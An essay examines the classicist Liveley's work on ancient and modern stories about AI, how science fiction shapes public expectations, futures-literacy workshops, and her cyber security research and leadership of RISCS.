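Alcinous does express a different fear. Immediately after praising the ships, he recalls his father's prophecy that Poseidon, angry at the Phaeacians for carrying strangers safely home, will one day wreck a ship on its way back. The prophecy comes true in Book 13. A ship delivers Odysseus to Ithaca, just as the king wanted, and Poseidon punishes the Phaeacians for this by turning the ship to stone within sight of its own harbour.

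### Reading Homer with modern words

Henrickson (2020), reviewing *AI Narratives*, found many of the Homeric examples weak. Most would count only as weak AI, and Homer largely leaves the reader to infer their intelligence. For example, he says that the golden attendants can speak but gives them no lines. She also called the word "programmed" anachronistic, but conceded that it helps to show why the epics are still relevant, because they present intelligent machines as tools under human control.

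Her concession is fair but incomplete. "Programmed" conveys that the ship's purpose comes from someone else, but it also changes the story a little, because a program is a set of instructions and Alcinous needs only a destination, as a taxi driver does. The word also distracts from Alcinous's strangest claim, that the ships know what men are thinking.

Other classicists have since taken up the problem. In a 2025 review of the collection *Artificial intelligence in Greek and Roman epic*, Cuomo picks out a chapter by Ahuvia Kahane, who is unusual among the contributors in warning against finding robots and cyborgs in ancient Greece. She names Liveley as a pioneer of this kind of reading, whom several of the other contributors cite. Dusenbury calls Homer's golden attendants androids, though he observes that Homer had no word for "machine".

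Adrienne Mayor, a historian of science at Stanford, discusses many of the same myths in her book *Gods and Robots*, but is more interested in how they end. Hephaestus built Talos, a bronze giant who threw rocks at ships approaching Crete until the sorceress Medea pulled a bolt from his ankle and drained him. He also made Pandora, whom Zeus sent to punish humanity with a jar of miseries. In these stories, such beings are safe among the gods, but as Mayor puts it in Stanford News' *Stanford researcher examines earliest concepts of artificial intelligence, robots in ancient myths*, none of the myths "has a good ending once the artificial beings are sent to Earth".

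Mayor therefore finds the danger in the move from heaven to earth, while Liveley looks for it in the relation between a machine and whoever commands it. Talos and Pandora suit Mayor's account better than Liveley's, because both carry out the task they were made for. The Phaeacian ships are harder for Mayor to explain. They fall outside her generalisation because Hephaestus did not build them, but they are intelligent, serve mortals, and take Odysseus home after twenty years away. Liveley later wrote a more sympathetic chapter on Talos for the collection that includes Kahane's. She argues that the poet Apollonius gradually turns Talos from an "it" into a "he", and that Talos falls at the end like a tree, an image epic poets use for dying warriors.

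### Does fiction shape attitudes to AI?

Liveley took these stories to engineers and governments because, she argued, fiction "codes" public attitudes to AI. She had called the supporting research preliminary, but in the later case study the University of Bristol states that her research "shows" this, and uses the word "programmed". Liveley applied the same metaphor to the ships, and it suggests that stories put attitudes into people much as Alcinous gives a ship its destination.

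A 2020 survey suggests that frightening films do not simply program their viewers to fear AI. Researchers at the University of Delaware questioned 1,900 American adults and weighted the results to match the population. Of those who often watched science fiction, 67% wanted more effort to develop AI, compared with 55% of those who did not watch it. The survey cannot show that the films made anyone more favourable, since people who already like technology may choose to watch science fiction.

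In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) looked more closely at how people use these stories. They interviewed 60 students in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, none of whom was studying science or engineering. They interviewed half in 2021–22, before the release of ChatGPT, and half in 2024–25. They asked the students to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, however unlikely, and asked separately what the students expected to happen.

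Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction without prompting. Only eight said it had not influenced them, and seven of those eight mentioned it anyway. One student said *Terminator* had influenced him even though he had never seen it. To describe a bad future, students could borrow a plot from a film, and some just named a film and assumed the interviewer would understand. They had far less to draw on for a good future, which they often described as much like the present, but with robots to do the cooking and cleaning.

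Yet only two of them thought science fiction highly realistic. Six thought it entirely unrealistic, and most saw some truth in it, greatly exaggerated. A few had become more positive about AI because the films seemed so unfair. In the second round, students relied less on films and more on their own use of tools such as ChatGPT. Vicsek and Pinter conclude that science fiction strongly affects what people can imagine and has a partial, indirect effect on what they expect.

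This supports a weaker version of Liveley's claim. Stories gave the students their most vivid pictures of AI, but the students argued with those pictures and revised them, which a programmed ship could not do. The sample was small and unrepresentative, and the interviews cannot show what the students would have thought if they had grown up without the films. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a wider review of English-language research published up to 2025, similarly concludes that science fiction's effect on lay people is complex and depends heavily on context.

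Experiments can separate cause from effect more clearly. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025), researchers showed people short videos about language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. People whose video presented the models as companions believed more strongly than the other groups that such systems can have intentions or remember things. The result held in a second study with 604 people. The way AI is presented can therefore change what people believe about it, at least for a short time. But these videos were not fiction, and believing that a machine has intentions is different from being for or against it.

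None of this research tests the 3,000-year part of Liveley's argument. The Budapest students named modern films and television series. Homer's stories may have reached the students indirectly, through writers and directors who knew older stories, just as *Terminator* reached people who had never watched it. To show that, someone would have to trace particular patterns from one work to the next, as Liveley traced Aristotle's *muthos* through a Russian translation to the Formalists. The database she planned would have been a good place to start.

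## Imagining the future and cyber security, 2017 to 2026

Liveley was writing about imagined futures before the Turing fellowship began. In 2017 she published work on anticipation, which is the use of ideas about the future to decide what to do now. Governments and companies do this whenever they assess a risk, often using scenarios, which are short accounts of how things might turn out. A scenario has people, a sequence of events and a teller who chose what to leave out, and it describes something that has not happened. Liveley therefore treats scenarios as fiction, which a narratologist can analyse like any other story.

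She later co-founded FLiNT (Futures Literacy through Narrative), where she worked with Will Slocombe, a literary scholar at Liverpool, and Emily Spiers of Lancaster University's Institute for Social Futures. UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, promotes futures literacy as a skill that anyone can learn. Futures-literate people notice what they assume about the future and can try out different assumptions, though they don't necessarily predict better than others. FLiNT's partners included the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, a network of civil servants who work on futures, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps defend the UK's computer systems.

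Defenders have to prepare for attacks that nobody has tried yet, so the NCSC had good reason to be interested. In 2020 Liveley became a fellow of the Research Institute for Sociotechnical Cyber Security (RISCS), which the NCSC funds. She describes some of her work there in RISCS's *Annual Report 2021*. In spring 2021 she and other FLiNT members helped write fictional news stories about cyber security in the car industry. Company directors could read one and ask whether their own plans would have worked.

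In another project she mapped the stories that people tell about cyber security and concluded that the NCSC's part in them was the "donor" or "helper", who equips the hero to defeat the villain. The hero is the business or citizen under attack, and she advised the NCSC to present itself as a mentor with free tools. These roles come from Propp's study of Russian folktales, which she had discussed in *Narratology*. The role doesn't fit a public body exactly, because Propp's donor usually tests the hero before giving help, but the general advice is sensible.

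### The principle of minimal departure

In 2021 Liveley, Slocombe and Spiers set out the theory behind this work in *Futures Literacy through Narrative*. They argue that people imagine the future from where they stand now, and so risk filling it with present concerns. They explain this habit with a principle from the study of fiction that builds on a 1978 paper by the philosopher David Lewis. One of Lewis's examples is that Sherlock Holmes lives nearer to Paddington Station than to Waterloo, although Conan Doyle never says so. To explain why such things are true in a story, Lewis considered the possible worlds in which someone tells the story as known fact. He proposed that a statement is true in the story if at least one of those worlds where it holds differs less from the real world than any where it fails. Holmes therefore lives nearer to Paddington, because moving Baker Street across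 London would be a needless change from the real world.

In 1980 the literary theorist Marie-Laure Ryan named this the principle of minimal departure and applied it to every kind of imagined world. People picture such a world as "the closest possible to the reality we know" until they learn otherwise. In one of her examples, readers of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky" make sense of creatures they have never heard of by giving them familiar features.

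Liveley and her co-authors extend the principle to the future. Suppose a health official reads that by 2040 an AI system will make every diagnosis in British hospitals. The official will probably imagine a waiting room, a patient who has travelled there, and a doctor who signs off the result. The sentence mentions none of these details, which come from the hospitals of today. An official who doesn't notice this may plan carefully for how doctors should check the system, but never ask whether any doctors will still know enough to do so.

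Ryan added in 1991 that the principle also works in reverse, so people may use fiction to fill gaps in their knowledge of the real world. The official, who has never seen a machine that diagnoses everyone, may picture one from a film, perhaps a single mind that speaks calmly and hides things from the staff. Liveley and colleagues warn that such borrowing makes scenarios more dramatic and dystopian than they should be.

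The students interviewed in Budapest did both. They stayed close to the present for the good futures they imagined and borrowed from films for the bad ones. The match with Ryan's principle is more persuasive because the interviewers weren't testing it.

It is less clear that minimal departure is a bias, as Liveley and her co-authors call it. Readers use Lewis's rule to work out what is true in a story. When people apply it to the future they can be right or wrong, and over a year or two they will mostly be right, because most things stay the same. Showing a bias would require evidence that people expect too little change. The article cites research on scripts and frames, but this mainly supports the more modest point that people understand new things through old patterns. Borrowing from films can also make people expect too much change. The principle and its reverse therefore have opposite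 effects on expectations, and the theory gives no way to tell which effect will be stronger.

### Speaking as someone else

In its workshops, FLiNT tries to loosen these habits by having people imagine the future as somebody else. Each participant invents a character, first alone with guidance and then in conversation with the group. Speaking in character, the participants then negotiate a possible world that could bring all the characters together by a given date. A facilitator asks the characters what they value and believe, and interrupts when participants fall back on present-day assumptions. In June 2020 one group used the method to imagine academic research in 2030.

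Liveley and her colleagues noticed that during play, participants would call each other by their characters' names, slip into answering a question as "I", and then go back to "she" or "he". In Plato's terms, they were moving between plain narration and mimesis, and the workshops depend on the same effect on the speaker that made Socrates distrust mimesis. Liveley and her colleagues argue that meeting a character one cannot fully understand is good practice for thinking about an equally unfamiliar future.

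But the participants make these characters from what they already know, so minimal departure should limit the characters as much as it limits the future they imagine. Working in a group helps, since everyone has to deal with characters that other people invented. It helps less if they all have similar jobs and backgrounds.

The article's practical evidence is the organisers' experience and one participant's comment that they had learned "the future is something I have the power to impact". This shows that the participant felt more confident, but not that anyone imagined a possibility they would otherwise have missed. No comparison group discussed the same question without characters.

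Such comparisons are possible. In a forecasting tournament that began in 2011 with funding from US intelligence, Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and colleagues gave randomly chosen volunteers a short training in probability, and these volunteers made more accurate forecasts than the untrained ones. A trial of futures literacy could count how many different futures each group considered, or have outsiders judge each group's plans. Accuracy would be the wrong measure, because futures literacy does not aim at prediction.

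*Governing anticipation*, a critical study of UNESCO's programme, draws on Michel Foucault's work on how governing extends to the way people govern themselves. It finds that UNESCO treats anticipation as a natural capacity that individuals can work on and control. The participant's comment then looks less encouraging, because a workshop can leave people feeling responsible for the future without giving them more influence over it.

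### Science fiction as a test of assumptions

Liveley and her co-authors also recommend science fiction, despite their warning about films. They say that people who work on futures tend to ignore it because it is invented and its predictions are usually wrong, but that prediction was never its main value. Even its famous successes are doubtful. William Gibson gets credit for foreseeing cyberspace in his 1984 novel *Neuromancer*, but people may see the likeness only because they already know the book and use it to make sense of the technology.

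They argue that science fiction is good at introducing one new thing and following its effects on society. They quote the novelist Frederik Pohl, who said that a good story should predict "not the automobile but the traffic jam". They contrast this with extrapolation, which extends a trend such as population growth on the assumption that other conditions will stay the same. A speculative story can change those conditions too. It also makes the present look strange, so readers may notice assumptions they had taken for granted.

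The critic Gary Westfahl, whom they also discuss, listed the mistakes that science fiction writers keep making. Writers assume, for example, that people will adopt every new technology, that it will completely replace the old one, and that major changes happen suddenly and visibly. He suggested, half-jokingly, using the list to rule out predictions. It would work equally well as a checklist for government scenarios, which can contain the same errors.

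So science fiction is useful when read critically, but it misleads people who borrow from it without noticing. The distinction is reasonable, though critical readers may still borrow from science fiction, as the Budapest students did.

### Foresight and the ethics of AI

Liveley applied these ideas to AI in *AI Futures Literacy* (2022), a short commentary for an engineering magazine. She argues that people who think about the ethics of AI are thinking about the future. They imagine what a system might do, estimate how likely and how serious the harm would be, and plan ways to reduce it. If so, poor foresight leads to ethical mistakes, because a committee that cannot imagine a certain kind of harm will not guard against it.

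Liveley finds the usual methods of foresight badly out of date. In 1967 the philosopher Nicholas Rescher listed three: extending past experience, building models and asking experts. She thinks the standard methods have changed little since. All three start from what people already know, so minimal departure is likely to affect them.

She adds that biases shape how AI systems, as well as people, anticipate the future. A system trained on a company's past appointments, for instance, may predict that the best candidates will resemble the people the company hired before. Someone who relies on such a system to correct human assumptions may end up repeating them.

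Liveley also mentions a "modern indentured servitude" that technology brings about. The phrase appears in the title of the editorial in the same issue of IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2022). Here people are at risk of servitude, whereas in her chapter on Homer the machines were the slaves.

Her account of AI ethics leaves out the many ethical questions that concern the present. Someone refused a loan by a biased program, for example, needs a remedy now. The Royal Society's workshops had raised the fear that talk of robot uprisings would distract from such harms, and treating ethics as a branch of foresight could do the same.

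### Wolves, seeds and a new kind of chip

The most detailed record of Liveley's methods in use comes from Digital Security by Design, a UK programme to promote computer chips based on a design called CHERI. CHERI prevents programs from using memory they have no permission to use, and divides software into compartments so that a fault in one is less likely to spread. A research group called Discribe provided the programme's social science, and Liveley led the group's work on futures. Liveley and Coles-Kemp (2022), in *Futures*, report on the first year. Lizzie Coles-Kemp, of Royal Holloway, studies who bears responsibility for digital security.

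Between November 2020 and January 2021 they interviewed 11 people closely involved in the programme. Interviewees compared CHERI to a set of Russian dolls, a hug from someone wearing boxing gloves, and a dry-stone wall in which one stone can crumble without bringing down the rest. Another comparison was to a concrete house in an earthquake zone, strong but perhaps too brittle. Some thought CHERI would transform digital security, while others expected business as usual.

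In March 2021, 20 people joined a three-hour online workshop run with StoryFutures, which specialises in immersive storytelling, and the theatre company Punchdrunk. They watched a short film about the wolves that returned to Yellowstone National Park in 1995. In the film, the wolves reduce the number of deer and frighten the rest away from their usual places, so plants grow back and the rivers change course. The organisers asked what might follow if CHERI entered digital security like the wolves. One participant pointed out that the deer were no better off, and that in cyber security, too, one party's benefit may be another's loss. The comparison was also useful where it failed, because it showed that most users, unlike the deer, would not notice the change. CHERI would have blocked the weakness that let the WannaCry ransomware spread, without any visible difference to their computers.

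Liveley and Coles-Kemp said they would watch for "narrative bias", but some of their own material shows how hard that is. The report repeats as fact the story that the wolves changed the rivers, though ecologists dispute how much they did. To show how badly people predict technology, it also quotes Thomas Watson of IBM on a world market for "maybe five computers" and President Hayes on the uselessness of the telephone. There is no good evidence that either man said these things, and the quotations survive because they make good stories.

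The second workshop, in May, had 15 participants and used 12 "seeds of change", headlines from an imagined 2030. Each group put a seed at the centre of a diagram called a Futures Wheel. They wrote its immediate political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental consequences around it, then the consequences of those. In one seed, Glasgow monitors what households eat and drink through their recycling. Participants first thought of more efficient waste collection, leaked data and insurers building risk profiles. They then imagined more fly-tipping, a boom in burger bars as people ate out to hide certain rubbish from the council, and a scandal over evictions from social housing.

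This is close to Pohl's traffic jam, and the wheel produced consequences that a simple forecast would miss. The seeds were weaker. For four of the 12, including the Glasgow scheme, participants observed that CHERI was not necessarily what would make the scenario possible. One participant wondered what "the villains" would be doing in these futures, and none of the 12 headlines mentions a hacker.

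Liveley and Coles-Kemp concluded that the people behind the programme had no shared idea of what it was for. But participants agreed that CHERI would stop only certain low-level attacks and that attackers would probably turn to easier human targets. The report therefore recommends publicising the technology's limits along with its benefits. This is good advice. Two of the seeds had explored what might happen if someone called such systems "unhackable". Participants praised the workshops, particularly for making them think about indirect effects. But it is hard to judge how much the storytelling contributed, because the interviews had already revealed the disagreement and nobody ran an ordinary expert meeting for comparison.

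### Directing RISCS

According to RISCS's *About Us*, the institute moved to Bristol in January 2023 with Liveley as director. Its first director was Angela Sasse, followed by Madeline Carr and Tristan Caulfield. When the University of Bristol announced the appointment, Liveley admitted that cyber security might look like "a pretty radical departure" for a classicist, but said she studies the frames, schemata and scripts that "programme" stories about people and technology, so leading the institute felt like "a natural extension of my research".

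The explanation is convincing for part of the job. RISCS has long opposed the idea that people are the weakest link in cyber security, a story in which the ordinary user lets everybody down. Davies discusses another story about security in a 2025 blog post, *Responding to BBC Panorama's 'Fighting Cyber Criminals'*, arguing that the documentary made hackers look all-powerful and security look like work for elite spies, which may discourage small businesses from taking simple precautions.

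Much of the institute's other work has little to do with narratology. RISCS's *Annual Report 2023/24* covers ransomware research that found no strong support for the common belief that insured victims pay far more readily. It also lists three projects for the Cabinet Office: a plan for making government organisations resilient to known methods of attack by 2030, a review of ways to measure cyber risk, and a study of human risk factors and accessibility. Slocombe led the futures part of the 2030 plan, so FLiNT's approach reached government strategy, though others supplied most of the expertise.

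Around the same time, according to RISCS, Liveley was also a co-investigator on futures methods at the Centre for Sociodigital Futures and co-led a project on equitable privacy with the computer scientist Awais Rashid. By mid-2025 she and Coles-Kemp were inviting contributors to a series of short books from Bristol University Press, according to RISCS's *News and Other Opportunities*. A chapter on Homer, Hesiod and cyber security followed in 2026, and another piece, "Back to the Future?", was in press.

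### The dangers of AI

As director, Liveley has spoken about AI mainly through the stories people tell about it. In June 2023 she and Reid Derby of the Office of the Chief Scientific Adviser co-hosted ChelTechne, a two-day meeting on AI at the Cheltenham Science Festival. Hage (2023) reported the plans beforehand in *Science Festival announces major symposium on artificial intelligence*. The guests included academics, intelligence officials, technology companies and artists.

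Liveley, Derby and Marieke Navin, the festival's head of programming, published a report that October. According to a summary by Cheltenham Festivals, it argues that popular stories distort how professionals, as well as the public, understand and develop AI. They give machines human qualities or superhuman power, and present the future as either wonderful or terrible. The report calls for scientists and engineers to work with storytellers and philosophers on better stories. Liveley complained of "unhelpful binaries" and said that people needed to "grapple with AI's realities". She also called for urgent international leadership and collaboration on AI ethics.

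In these remarks she doesn't estimate how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe or say what would prevent one. Her criticism of the stories cannot settle the likelihood, because a prediction can follow the plot of a film and still be correct. Whether a story exaggerates a machine's power also depends on what machines can do, which changes quickly. In her director's message for 2023/24, Liveley joked that a challenge at the institute's 2023 conference had shown its members to be "considerably smarter than ChatGPT". RISCS nevertheless listed cyber harms involving AI and language models among its near-term research priorities, and future threats from them among its longer-term ones. Its members also made a submission to the British government's international AI summit in November 2023.

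Liveley gave the opening talk at a symposium on future narratives in Bristol in May 2024. Thirlway, in *ECR Narrating Futures Symposium*, recalls that Liveley discussed why stories are "good to think with" and why, in some cases, they might not be.
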